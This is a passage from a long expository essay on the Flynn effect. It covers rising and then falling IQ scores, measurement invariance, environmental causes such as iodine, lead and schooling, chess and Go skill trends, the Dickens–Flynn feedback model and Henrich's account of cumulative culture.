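Projected back over a century, a gain of 0.3 points a year gives the average person of 1900 an IQ of about 70 by the standards of 2000. Flynn calculated 67 for Americans. These figures are awkward because psychologists today treat scores below about 70 as a sign of intellectual disability.

British results on Raven's test give a similar figure. The test's publishers had scores for people aged 25 to 65 in both 1942 and 1992. The bottom 90 percent of Britons born in 1877 did worse than a person born in 1967 with an IQ of 75. If scores followed a bell curve with the usual spread, the average Briton born in 1877 would have had an IQ of 56 by the standards of the 1967 group. But those born in 1877 took the test at 65, when performance on it has declined, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Flynn thought that, even allowing for this, the share below 75 could hardly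 have been under 70 percent, which implies an average of about 67.

Flynn then asked what people with such scores should have been unable to do. Jensen had written that people who score 75 or less can follow baseball avidly without quite knowing its rules or the size of a team. Flynn argued that if the scores meant the same thing in every generation, most late Victorians could not have followed cricket, and almost 40 percent of Dutch men in 1952 could not have followed football. He also imagined a Dutch teacher with an IQ of 110. On the same assumption, she would have been brighter than three quarters of her pupils in 1952 but less bright than three quarters of them by 1982. Over his own career, Flynn had seen each generation of students get taller, until many were taller than he was. He doubted that any Dutch teacher had seen pupils' intelligence rise in the same way.

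The projection also cannot be extended very far back. At 2.8 points per decade, the boys of House F in Nippur would have had an average IQ of about −950. Whatever drove the rise must have begun recently, and the slow gains Pietschnig and Voracek found for the years before the 1920s suggest it was just beginning then.

Flynn eventually concluded that people had picked up new habits of thought. When asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a person today will say that both are mammals. A farmer in 1900 might well have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. His answer is true, and more useful to him, but it scores nothing because the examiner gives credit for sorting things into abstract classes. Raven's test rewards a similar habit, since a person has to take seriously shapes that have no use and represent nothing, and look for a rule that connects them. According to Flynn, twentieth-century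 schools and jobs spread this way of thinking, once found mostly among people with a scientific education.

He drew support from interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria held with peasants in Uzbekistan in the early 1930s. Luria told them that all bears in the far north are white, then asked what colour the bears were in a particular place there. Some replied that they had never been there and would not speak about what they had not seen. They were competent adults who managed farms, but they lacked the habit of reasoning from a premise for its own sake.

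This account explains why scores on Similarities and Raven's, two very different tests, rose together while vocabulary and arithmetic scores lagged. It also resolves the cricket problem, since a person can follow a game without sorting anything into abstract classes. Its weakness is that it relies on Luria's interviews with peasants as evidence about the Americans and Britons of 1900, whom nobody interviewed in this way. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of a 20-point gain on Similarities comes from the habit of classifying.

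### Memory span and reaction time

If people's brains had been improving generally, scores on simple mental tasks should have risen too. In the digit span test, a person repeats a string of digits read out by an examiner, either in the same order or backwards. Neither schooling nor scientific habits of mind obviously help with this task. Gilles Gignac, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, reviewed 85 years of results and found no rise on either version, according to a conference abstract that Thompson (2014) reprinted on his blog.

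In a larger review, *The Flynn effect for verbal and visuospatial short-term and working memory*, Wongupparaj and colleagues (2017) found small trends in both directions. They collected 1,754 samples with 139,677 people over 43 years and correlated each sample's average with its year of publication. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfectly steady rise, and 0 no trend. The correlation was 0.12 for forward digit span and −0.06 for backward digit span. On a task in which people tap a series of blocks in the order they have just seen, or in reverse, it was 0.10 forwards and −0.17 backwards. Repeating digits backwards is harder because a person has to rearrange the string while holding it in mind. It also relates more closely to reasoning, so a small decline there fits badly with a large rise in general mental power.

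Other kinds of memory and attention have improved. *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations* (Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig, 2026) compares 128,610 people over 50 in 22 countries between 2005 and 2022, counting each person once. Later groups remembered more words from a list of ten, by 0.38 standard deviations immediately after hearing it and 0.27 after a delay. But they also had more schooling, and the gains shrank considerably once the researchers adjusted for age and education. *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* pools results on a concentration test from 32 countries between 1990 and 2021. Adults improved moderately but children did not, which again looks more like an effect of how people live than of the brains they start with.

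Reaction time is the one measure that has led some researchers to argue for a large decline in intelligence. Francis Galton timed thousands of visitors to his London laboratory in the 1880s and 1890s and found that young adults responded to a visual signal in less than 190 milliseconds. Later studies have typically reported around 250 milliseconds. People with quicker reactions tend to do somewhat better on intelligence tests, and *Were the Victorians Cleverer than Us?* (Woodley, te Nijenhuis and Murphy, 2013) used that relationship to estimate from the slowing that general intelligence has fallen by 13 or 14 IQ points since Victorian times.

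The conversion is valid only if Galton's apparatus and a modern computer measure the same interval. Yulia Dodonova and Yury Dodonov replied in the same year that the studies differed too much in equipment and procedure to form a single series. David Woods and colleagues (2015) then timed 1,469 adults on a carefully calibrated computer. The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting hardware delays. Some of the volunteers were as old as 65, and reactions slow with age. The remaining gap between Galton's visitors and people today is small, and a slight error in a Victorian instrument could account for it. Andrzejewski and colleagues describe the trend on modern tests of processing speed as largely stable. These results are not good evidence for either a 13-point decline or a rise.

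### When the same score means something different

The same question can be harder for one generation than for another of equal ability, which makes their scores hard to compare. If a vocabulary test from 1950 includes a word that has since dropped out of use, a young person today who learns words as easily as her grandmother did is more likely to get it wrong. Psychologists say that a test has *measurement invariance* when people with the same underlying ability get the same score on average, whichever generation they belong to.

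The idea is easiest to see in the model that researchers use to check it. For each subtest,

average score = *τ* + *λ* × average ability

Here *λ* is how strongly the subtest depends on the underlying ability, and *τ* is the score that people at a fixed reference level of ability get. If *λ* stays the same, the change between two generations has two parts:

change in score = change in *τ* + *λ* × change in ability

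Under measurement invariance, *τ* doesn't change, so the whole of a gain reflects ability, and a subtest with twice the *λ* should show twice the gain. If scores rise sharply on one subtest but don't change on another that depends on the same ability, *τ* must have changed for at least one of them, meaning that people of equal ability now find that subtest easier or harder than before.

Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) checked this in *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?*, using five sets of scores from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. One set compared Dutch adults in the late 1960s with those in the late 1990s, and the Estonian set went back to the 1930s. Measurement invariance failed in all five. Scores on some subtests changed as expected, but others changed too much or too little for a change in the underlying abilities to explain. The raw gains were therefore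 not a clean measure of how much those abilities had grown, though the abilities could also have grown.

Guessing can raise *τ*. On a multiple-choice test, a generation that guesses when it is stuck will outscore an equally able one that leaves the answer blank. Pietschnig and Voracek cite direct evidence that people guess more than they used to and that this accounts for part of the gains on both fluid and crystallised tests. Substantial gains remained after researchers corrected for guessing. Guessing also can't explain the early part of the rise, which came before most of the fast multiple-choice tests, or the improvement on tests where people must produce the answer themselves.

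Psychologists have mostly argued about a related question, whether *g* itself has risen. *To g or Not to g?* describes two camps. One regards the gains as "hollow", because people have become better at certain subtests without any growth in what the tests have in common. The other replies that better conditions let people specialise, so we should expect uneven gains. Pietschnig and Voracek sided with the first camp, since the tests most closely tied to *g* had gained least. They assumed, following earlier research, that crystallised tests reflect *g* most and fluid tests least. But Jensen had described Raven's, a fluid test, as an almost pure measure of *g*, and Flynn pointed out that by this standard *g* had risen enormously. Whether the same gains count as a rise in *g* therefore depends on a prior assumption about which tests measure it best.

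Flynn concluded that if a generation can gain 18 points on the best available measure of *g* without achieving correspondingly more, then *g* is a poor guide to differences between generations, however well it ranks people of the same age and country.

### The gains slow down and reverse

Around 2000, scores in several countries began to fall. Armies again supplied the first evidence. The review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* describes a rise among Danish conscripts from the 1950s to the 1980s and a decline from the early 2000s. In Finland, scores rose until 1997 and then fell. In Norway, they rose until the mid-1990s, after which arithmetic and vocabulary scores dropped sharply. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites one review that found declines in seven European countries and a later synthesis that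 found them in 13 countries on four continents.

The researchers who reported the Finnish decline suggested that less intelligent people had been having more children. If that were the cause, the decline should appear between families but not among brothers, who have the same parents. Norway's records allowed a check, because nearly all young men there took the army's test and the population register identifies brothers. In *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg used the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose until about the birth year 1975 and fell afterwards, and they could reproduce the whole pattern, including the turning point, from differences between brothers alone. So the rise and the decline both came from something that changed within families over time. Immigration, differences in family size and genetic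 trends in the population cannot explain that.

This is the strongest evidence about causes in the literature, but it neither identifies the cause nor shows that Norwegians had become worse at thinking. The Nordic review mentions one explanation, which is that people had formed new habits, such as using a device for arithmetic, and that vocabulary lists had gone out of date. It also cites a recent analysis of the Norwegian scores that attributes much of the change in them to changes in how the test works and to people's abilities becoming more specialised. In France, where scores seemed to fall by 3.8 points between 1999 and 2009, Corentin Gonthier and colleagues (2021) traced the fall to questions about cultural knowledge that had become harder for reasons other than ability. It would be inconsistent to accept that old questions had exaggerated the rise and then take every fall at face value.

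In *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (2023), Dworak, Revelle and Condon examined the scores of 394,378 American adults who took a free online test between 2006 and 2018. Among people of the same age, overall scores fell by 0.013 standard deviations a year, or about 2 IQ points per decade. After adjustment for education and gender, the decline was closer to 3.5 points per decade. The decline was steepest among people aged 18 to 24. Scores on pattern completion and number series fell, verbal reasoning hardly changed, and mental rotation rose by 4.5 points per decade before any adjustment. However, people chose to take this test, and the kind of person who does so may have changed over the twelve years. People who take it on a phone may also try less hard than those who took it at a desk in 2006.

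A decline among German students is harder to explain away. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that fluid ability fell between 2012 and 2022 in samples chosen to represent the whole student population, on a test that worked the same way in both years. For most of the twentieth century, fluid ability had risen faster than other abilities.

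Among older people, scores are still rising. Andrzejewski and colleagues found that Europeans over 50 could name more animals in a minute in 2022 than people of similar ages could in 2005. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations, equivalent to 7 IQ points. Scores in mental arithmetic barely improved. Many of the people tested were born between the 1930s and the 1960s, so the gains of the mid-twentieth century may only now be showing up in the older age groups.

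Results on tests of practical skills do not follow the IQ trends closely. According to a 2022 study that Dworak and colleagues summarise, American scores on school tests, including the OECD's PISA tests for 15-year-olds, have risen over the decades, more in maths than in reading, but the gains have slowed. The OECD also tests adults aged 16 to 65 in reading and arithmetic. Its second round of results, published in December 2024, showed that literacy had improved significantly over the previous decade in only two countries, Finland and Denmark. Conscripts' IQ scores had declined in both. The OECD surveys cover different people and later years than the conscript tests, so the two trends don't contradict each other, but they suggest that neither is a reliable measure of a whole nation's intelligence.

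Some researchers think that the sources of the gains have run out. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, a study of Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, gives better nutrition and medical care around birth as examples. Once nearly every infant has enough to eat, feeding infants better adds little. This explains a plateau well but a fall less well, unless conditions have worsened in some way that nobody has yet identified.

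### What kind of growth this was

The twentieth-century gains were not growth in learning machinery. The breeders' equation from the discussion of farming, *R* = *h*²*S*, shows that genetic change falls far short of explaining them. A rise of 0.3 points a year comes to 7.5 points per generation. With a heritability of one half, parents would have had to average 15 points above their own generation, every generation, so people of below-average intelligence would have had almost no children. Nothing like that happened, and in Iceland the genetic score for schooling was falling slightly.

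A subtler genetic explanation is that people began to marry outside their own villages, so fewer children inherited two copies of the same harmful variant. Pietschnig and Voracek cite estimates that this could have added about 3 points in 50 years under the best conditions. In rural Kenya, children's scores rose by 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998, or about 25 points in 14 years, though the population's genes can hardly have changed in that time.

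Better food and health probably improved the physical condition of the brain, and the larger skulls in the Framingham study fit with that. But good nourishment helps a brain work better without changing its inherited design. Digit span scores stayed flat, which suggests that the improvement did not extend to every basic capacity.

The remaining explanations are trained ability and changes in how people respond to tests. Both contributed, but because measurement invariance fails, no one can say how much each did. Most of the rise in abstract reasoning was probably a real change in what people could do, since gains remain after corrections for guessing and appear on tests as different as Raven's and Similarities. But the change was much narrower than 30 points of IQ suggests. People became far better at treating unfamiliar material as an abstract problem, a skill that matters a lot in science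 and programming but little in following cricket. Flynn's critics sometimes mention that top chess players have become younger and that scientific articles and patents have multiplied. Those trends are consistent with a real gain, but chess players are also better trained than they used to be, and there are many more scientists.

These results don't directly test the premise that the brain has stayed fixed, because the environmental gains would have hidden any slow inherited change. They do show that average scores on the best available tests can change by two standard deviations while the brain's learning machinery stays practically the same.

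If the gains had come mainly from self-improvement, with each generation's higher ability raising the next generation's, we might expect them to have sped up as they accumulated. Instead, they were fastest between the world wars, when average scores were still low, and in several countries young people now score lower than their parents' generation.

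## How the same brain comes to perform better

Test scores rose by nearly 30 points in a century, while people's inherited ability to learn barely changed. So the causes must lie in what happens to people after conception: how healthy they are, how long they go to school, which tools of thought they learn and how much they practise. Researchers have measured the effects of all four, some much better than others.

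### Iodine, lead and hookworm

An unborn child's brain needs thyroid hormones to develop, and the body can't make them without iodine. In 1924 American companies began adding iodine to table salt. The economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil (2017) compared men born shortly before and after the change, in regions with more and less natural iodine. They had no individual test scores, so they looked at which recruits in the Second World War went to the Army Air Forces, which took higher-scoring men. By their estimate, iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. That averages out at nearly 4 points for the whole country, about as much as the Flynn effect adds in a little over a decade.

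Lead exposure lowers IQ scores. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues (2005) pooled seven studies of 1,333 children and found that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre went with a loss of about 4 IQ points. Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that leaded petrol lowered the scores of Americans born in the late 1960s by about 6 points on average. American scores were rising even while lead pollution was getting worse, so cleaner air can't explain those gains, though it may have helped later generations.

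Some of the effect of better health probably came through schooling. Around 1910, about 40 percent of school-age children in the American South had hookworm, an intestinal parasite that causes anaemia and tiredness. Hoyt Bleakley (2007) found that after a campaign to treat the infection, school enrolment, attendance and literacy rose most where it had been most common.

### What a year of school adds

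People who stay at school longer score higher on intelligence tests, but children who score well also tend to stay longer, so the correlation doesn't show by itself that schooling raises scores. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that had some way to separate the two effects.

| Who is compared | Gain per extra year, in IQ points | Average age at the later test |
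|---|---|---|
| People with the same early test score but different amounts of later education | 1.2 | 63 |
| People schooled before and after a reform that lengthened compulsory education | 2.1 | 48 |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | 10 |

A Norwegian reform is an example of the comparison in the middle row. In the 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling by two years, but municipalities made the change at different times, so a boy's schooling depended partly on where he lived. The army later tested nearly all of these boys, and each extra year of school had raised their scores by about 3.7 IQ points.

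The school-entry comparison is possible because two children born a few weeks apart can be a whole grade apart. Researchers work out how much scores rise with age within a grade, and attribute the remaining jump between grades to school. A study of 12,000 Israeli children found that a year of school raised their scores about twice as much as a year of growing older.

The figure of 5.2 is the least useful for judging lasting change. Many of the tests covered skills that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic, and the gain on those was 6.2 points, against 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found no study of this kind that had followed the children into adulthood. The reforms give better evidence of lasting change, since the gain was no smaller among people tested in their seventies than among 18-year-olds. But a reform affects only those who would otherwise have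 left school as early as the law allowed, so we can learn little from it about the value of a fourth year at university.

*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises doubts about the figure of 1.2 points a year for later education. Suppose two 12-year-olds both score 110, but one was having a bad day and would normally score 115. She is more likely to go to university and to score well on another test at 50. A researcher who compares the two will mistake a difference that already existed at 12 for an effect of university. The true effect of higher education could be smaller, or even zero.

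Nobody has shown that the benefits of extra years of schooling simply add up. If each year were worth 2 points, six more years would add 12, a large part of the twentieth-century rise. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expected the benefit to shrink with each additional year and knew of no rigorous study that had checked.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, used data on 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and ten different tests at 70. The results fitted best with education directly improving particular skills, rather than general intelligence, or *g*. If it had raised *g*, people with more schooling should have done better on all the tests, and most of all on those that depend most on *g*. In the terms of the measurement model described earlier, education had raised *τ* on some tests, meaning that people with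 more schooling found those tests easier than people of equal general ability with less.

This is one sample, and the people in it chose how long to study, but the result is what one might expect. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that knowledge can improve performance even on tests of reasoning and memory, because it supplies better strategies. A pupil who has learned to group items in a list will remember more of them, even if her underlying memory is no better. That is a real improvement, but it may not help her with a task where grouping is no use.

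### Classifying and reading

Alexander Luria's interviews in Central Asia in 1931 and 1932 suggest how quickly such strategies can spread. Besides asking about white bears, he showed people drawings of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which one did not belong. People who have been to school usually remove the log, because the others are tools. Many peasants refused to remove any of them because the saw and the hatchet were useless without wood, and one man, told that somebody else had removed the log, replied that this person probably had plenty of firewood.

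About four in five of the 26 illiterate peasants grouped objects by how people use them together. All 12 young people with a year or two of schooling grouped them by category. The samples are tiny, and the young people also differed from the peasants in age and in their work on the new collective farms. Some peasants knew the word "tool" but thought it irrelevant, which supports Flynn's view that the difference was one of habit. If a year or two of school can change such a habit, the rapid rise in average scores on this kind of question is not surprising.

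Luria could not tell whether reading or school had made the difference. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole were able to separate the two by studying the Vai people of Liberia, who have their own script, which many learn at home from friends or relatives. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), they reported that Vai who could read but had never been to school did little better than illiterate Vai at sorting objects or reasoning from premises. People who had been to school did better, above all at explaining their answers. Literacy did help with tasks close to reading and writing, such as giving clear instructions in a letter.

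Learning to read changes the brain, even in adults. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 people in Brazil and Portugal, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned as children. In good readers, written words set off a strong response in a patch on the underside of the left half of the brain, and spoken sentences set off a stronger response in areas that process speech sounds than in people who could not read. Most of these differences also appeared, though often more weakly, in those who had learned as adults. Learning to read may also have a drawback, since the same patch responded slightly less to faces in people who could read.

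Writing is too recent, and readers were too rare until modern times, for evolution to have built a part of the brain for reading. Dehaene proposes that learning to read recruits an area that already recognises objects and shapes. Brain scans of readers and illiterate people therefore differ, although both groups have the same learning machinery. So physical changes in the brain are not in themselves evidence against the fixed-brain premise.

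### Counting one's years

Historians can't test how well medieval peasants reasoned, but tax records often show the ages they gave. People who are unsure of their age tend to pick a round number, so old records contain too many people aged 30, 40 and 50. In *Quantifying Quantitative Literacy*, A'Hearn, Baten and Crayen (2009) used this habit, known as *age heaping*, to estimate what share of a population could handle simple numbers.

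They started from an index that demographers already used. If nobody rounds, about a fifth of adults should have an age that ends in 0 or 5. The Whipple index compares the actual number with that fifth:

*W* = 100 × (people reporting an age that ends in 0 or 5) ÷ (one fifth of all people)

It is 100 if nobody rounds and 500 if everybody does. The calculation has to cover an age range in which each final digit occurs equally often, such as 23 to 72. To make the result easier to read, A'Hearn and colleagues converted it into the percentage of people who report their age correctly:

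100 × (1 − (*W* − 100)/400)

For example, in a sample of nearly 650,000 Americans from the censuses of 1850, 1870 and 1900, about 29.2 percent gave an age ending in 0 or 5. That makes *W* 146 and the share who reported their age correctly 88.5 percent.

Tuscans rounded their ages much less in 1470 than in 1371, and by 1600 most people in western Europe could give their age accurately, long before mass schooling or factories. But progress since antiquity was not steady. Roman tombstones have about as much rounding as medieval Tuscan tax records or the censuses of some poor countries in the 1950s and 1960s. Populations many centuries apart can therefore be at the same level, and one of them can improve within a hundred years, a pattern that genetic change does not follow.

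The index may not measure ability alone. In the American sample, being able to read lowered a person's chance of giving a round age by about 4 percentage points. Among equally literate people, being born in a region with a literacy rate 10 points higher also lowered it by about 2 points. Someone who can barely count may know her age exactly if officials keep asking for it.

Brian A'Hearn later became a leading critic of the method he had helped to develop. In *Rethinking age heaping*, A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari (2022) found that education explained little of the variation in rounding in nineteenth-century Italian censuses. They concluded that the index mostly reflects how modern a society's economy and institutions are. Jörg Baten, who had also helped to develop the method, and two colleagues disputed this. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari replied in *Age heaping and its discontents* (2022)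 that their findings held up. The decline in rounding is good evidence that numbers became part of ordinary people's lives, but weak evidence of how well they could do sums.

### Expert skill in chess and Go

Board games avoid many of these problems. The rules of chess have not changed since the nineteenth century, players wrote down their moves, and a modern program can grade all of them by the same standard. In *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) graded more than 24,000 professional games played between 1890 and 2014 by comparing each move with the one a strong chess program would have made.

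Chess players improved steadily over the twentieth century. A typical player gets better quickly in youth and peaks at around 35, but later generations reached a high level at a younger age. According to Medical Xpress (2020), quality rose especially fast in the 1990s, when players could practise against strong computers at home. Strittmatter and colleagues found that the shift towards younger ages depended on when players were born, not on when they played. They think recent players had gained more experience by a given age. A player today also meets many more tournament opponents than one in 1900 did.

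These results concern a small elite. Far more people play chess than in 1890, which by itself raises the level of the best. Professionals also memorise openings prepared with a computer, so some of the good moves in recent games are not really their own.

Another study, *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches Reveals Population-Level Learning* (Ribeiro, Mendes and colleagues, 2013), examined over 70,000 games from 150 years and found signs of a limit to improvement. White moves first, which is a small advantage for a player who knows how to use it. White's average advantage had grown to 0.17 of a pawn, but the growth was slowing, on a curve that levels off at 0.23. At the estimated pace, closing about two thirds of the remaining gap would take 67 years. White's advantage is only an indirect sign of skill, but its growth has the usual shape of a learning curve.

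Professional players of the board game Go seem to have improved little in the decades before 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 in the first 60 moves of their games. For each one, KataGo, a program stronger than any human, simulated 10,000 continuations. The team then compared the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of play barely changed for the first 66 years. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and within two years professionals were playing much better.

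They also became better at playing new moves. Before 2016, a move that made a game differ from every earlier game on record was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the team's index of quality. Afterwards, it was 0.09 points worse.

Players had apparently learned something general about the game, beyond copying the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the 40 percent of moves that matched the program's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. They also found improvement in moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's line, which a memorised sequence would not have prepared them for. However, KataGo may favour the style of play that people pick up from programs like it.

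Go professionals before 2016 were full-time experts who had trained since childhood and could study each other's games, yet as a group they had almost stopped improving. They began improving again when they could learn from AI programs that played better than any human.

### A loop between ability and surroundings

A person who gets better at something tends to end up in surroundings that make her better still. Schooling is the best-documented case. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* compared people by whether they happened to inherit genetic variants associated with longer schooling or higher test scores. Each extra year of school raised intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, and higher intelligence led people to stay in school longer. The two effects were similar in strength.

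James Flynn and the economist William Dickens built a mathematical model of such loops to solve a puzzle about the Flynn effect. Identical twins who grow up apart have similar IQs as adults, and researchers had concluded from this that genes account for up to 75 percent of the variation, leaving as little as 25 percent for the environment. At 25 percent, the standard deviation of environmental effects would be √0.25 × 15 = 7.5 points, so the 20-point gains that had occurred in one generation would require the average environment to improve by 2.7 standard deviations. The typical person would have to live in conditions that only one in 260 of her parents' generation had enjoyed, which nobody believed.

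Dickens and Flynn (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, illustrate their answer with basketball. A boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his classmates enjoys the game more, so he plays more and improves. Then the school team picks him, and he gets professional coaching. By 18 he is far better than his classmates, and an identical twin raised elsewhere has probably improved in the same way. A twin study would attribute all of his advantage to genes, although most of it came from practice.

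The model needs only two equations. Let *M* be a person's ability, measured in IQ points above or below the average. It is the sum of a direct genetic contribution *G* and a contribution *E* from surroundings:

*M* = *G* + *E*

Surroundings depend partly on ability and partly on outside influences, *Z*, such as a good teacher or a new school law:

*E* = *kM* + *Z*

Here *k* is the feedback share, the part of any gain in ability that comes back as a further gain through better surroundings. Putting the second equation into the first gives *M* = *G* + *kM* + *Z*. Moving *kM* to the left and dividing by 1 − *k* gives

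*M* = (*G* + *Z*)/(1 − *k*)

Every lasting influence, whether genetic or external, is therefore multiplied by 1/(1 − *k*). Dickens's *What is g?* (2007) gives a more general version with the same structure, but with many abilities and separate scaling constants.

Suppose a new kind of schooling adds 3 points directly and *k* is 0.5. The 3 points lead to better surroundings, which add 1.5. Those 1.5 points lead to another 0.75, and so on. The total approaches 6 points but never exceeds it.

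| Feedback share *k* | Multiplier | Final gain from a 3-point push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 or more | none | no limit |

At *k* = 1, each round adds as much as the one before, and the formula no longer works because the loop never settles. When *k* is above 1, each round adds more than the last. At *k* = 1.1, the same 3-point push would grow to 48 points after ten rounds and to about 3,500 after fifty.

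The loop takes time to work, which resolves the puzzle. Genes act in the same direction throughout a person's life, so they get the full multiplier. Most differences in surroundings between people of the same generation are temporary, as when a child's keen neighbour moves away or a good teacher retires, so their effects are multiplied less. If *k* is 0.75, genes whose direct effects have a standard deviation of only 3 points will produce a standard deviation of 12, which is 64 percent of the variation in IQ. But a change that permanently affects a whole generation, such as longer schooling, also gets the full multiplier, so a gain of 20 points would need a direct effect of only 5.

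Flynn and Dickens added a *social multiplier*, because other people are an important part of anyone's surroundings. When some basketball players learned to shoot with either hand, their opponents had to learn it too, and the standard of play went up. If each member gains a share *s* of any rise in the group's average in this way, the multiplier for the average becomes 1/(1 − *k* − *s*). With *k* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.25, the multiplier is 4 instead of 2.

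### How strong the feedback is

The model shows that small causes could have produced large gains, but the size of those gains depends heavily on *k*. *Can GE-Covariance Originating in Phenotype to Environment Transmission Account for the Flynn Effect?* (De Kort, Dolan and colleagues, 2014) estimated *k* from several hundred pairs of Dutch twins who took intelligence tests at up to four ages between 5 and 12. It measured how strongly a child's ability at one age predicted the quality of their surroundings at the next. For full IQ, 0.385 of a gain came back through the child's own surroundings and another 0.070 through the twin's, so *k* was about 0.46 for a change that affects both children. For the non-verbal part of the test, it was 0.52. These values imply multipliers of about 1.8 and 2.1 once the feedback has fully accumulated.

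The genetic study of schooling gives a rough second estimate. A rise of one standard deviation in schooling raised intelligence by 0.57 standard deviations. If the effect of intelligence on schooling was about as large, the loop through schooling alone has a *k* of 0.57 × 0.57, or about 0.32, and a multiplier of 1.5. This estimate may be too high, because the measured effects could already include some of the feedback.

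Both estimates are well below 1, but neither is very secure. A standard model without feedback fitted the Dutch twin data about as well, so the data do not prove that the loop exists. De Kort and colleagues also left out the social multiplier, which nobody seems to have measured for IQ. Without it, a doubling would produce a 20-point gain only if the initial push were about 10 points, which is larger than the effect of most of the individual causes discussed above.

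Soon after the model appeared, critics also objected that if feedback had grown stronger during the century, it should have widened the differences between people as well as raising the average. The spread of IQ scores had hardly changed. Dickens and Flynn replied that the link between people's IQ and their surroundings had not grown much. Their answer is fair, because a push that reaches everyone shifts the whole distribution without widening it. But it means the gains must have come from new pushes rather than from an increase in *k*.

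Flynn and Dickens tentatively suggested that the pushes were schooling, nutrition and disease control until about 1950, then smaller families and more demanding jobs and leisure. Critics complained that the social multiplier cannot predict whether IQ will rise or fall. Dickens (2009) replied in *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)* that the multiplier only enlarges a change, and the push sets its direction. If young people began to read less, the multiplier would enlarge any resulting fall in IQ.

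It can also account for uneven gains. Dickens gives the example of a rule change that made basketball games twice as long and barred substituted players from returning. Players would train harder and all their skills would improve a little, but their endurance would improve a lot. They would be better players, especially under the new rules, even though their gains would not match the pattern of skills that had previously distinguished good players from bad ones. Society may have caused similarly uneven gains by rewarding abstract reasoning more than it used to.

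### Self-improvement with fixed machinery

People who use their abilities to get better surroundings, and then use those surroundings to improve their abilities, are improving themselves in an ordinary sense. The Dickens–Flynn model shows that this need not lead to runaway growth. The outcome depends on how much of each gain comes back as a further gain. While that share stays below one, a single push raises ability to a new level, then growth stops until there is another push. If the push ends, the gain shrinks again. Flynn and Dickens use this to explain why enrichment programmes often raise young children's scores at first, but the benefit fades after the children leave.

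The historical evidence fits this pattern better than accelerating growth. Iodised salt could end a deficiency only once. Go professionals stayed at the same level for decades until they had programs to learn from. The recent slowdown in IQ gains also fits. None of this proves that *k* is below one for every kind of learning. The model treats *k* as a constant, but it probably changes as people improve. The tenth book on a subject usually teaches less than the first, which would make *k* fall, though a new method of study that sped up all later learning would make it rise.

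The equations also leave out that each person's trained ability is lost when she dies. A Go master's daughter has to start from the rules, but she may well overtake her mother by the age of twenty because she can learn what other people have stored and passed on, through her mother's game records, a good teacher and the Go program KataGo.

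## How societies grow more capable without smarter members

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) describes how hunters in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows. The procedure took 14 steps, ten materials and seven tools, four of which had no other use. A small mistake in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers could ruin the arrow, so someone starting from nothing would probably never have worked out the procedure. Each hunter instead learned it from people who already knew it, and occasionally a hunter found a better way to do one of the steps.

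*Cumulative culture* is knowledge that builds up over generations until it exceeds what any one person could invent. It lets a society grow more capable for thousands of years while its members' innate ability to learn stays the same.

### Copying the best

Learners pay most attention to people who are visibly good at something, so a better arrow tends to become the usual arrow, whether it came from a careful experiment or a lucky mistake. If people copied each other at random, a good new idea would be about as likely to vanish as to spread. In *Infinite Stupidity* (2011), the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel points out that a person can copy a good spear without understanding why it is good.

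Writing allows people to learn from someone who is far away or dead, as the Babylonian trainee with the square root of 2 probably did. Division of labour helps too, because nobody has to learn everything and specialists get more practice. Nobody in such a society needs to understand all of it. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that earlier leaps in intelligence were social, and gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy.

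### When skills grow and when they decay

Most pupils end up less skilled than the master they copy. Henrich built a model to find out when a society can make up for that loss of skill.

In the model, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. The most common result is a skill level *α* below that person's, and *β* measures how widely results vary between learners. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, so a few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment.

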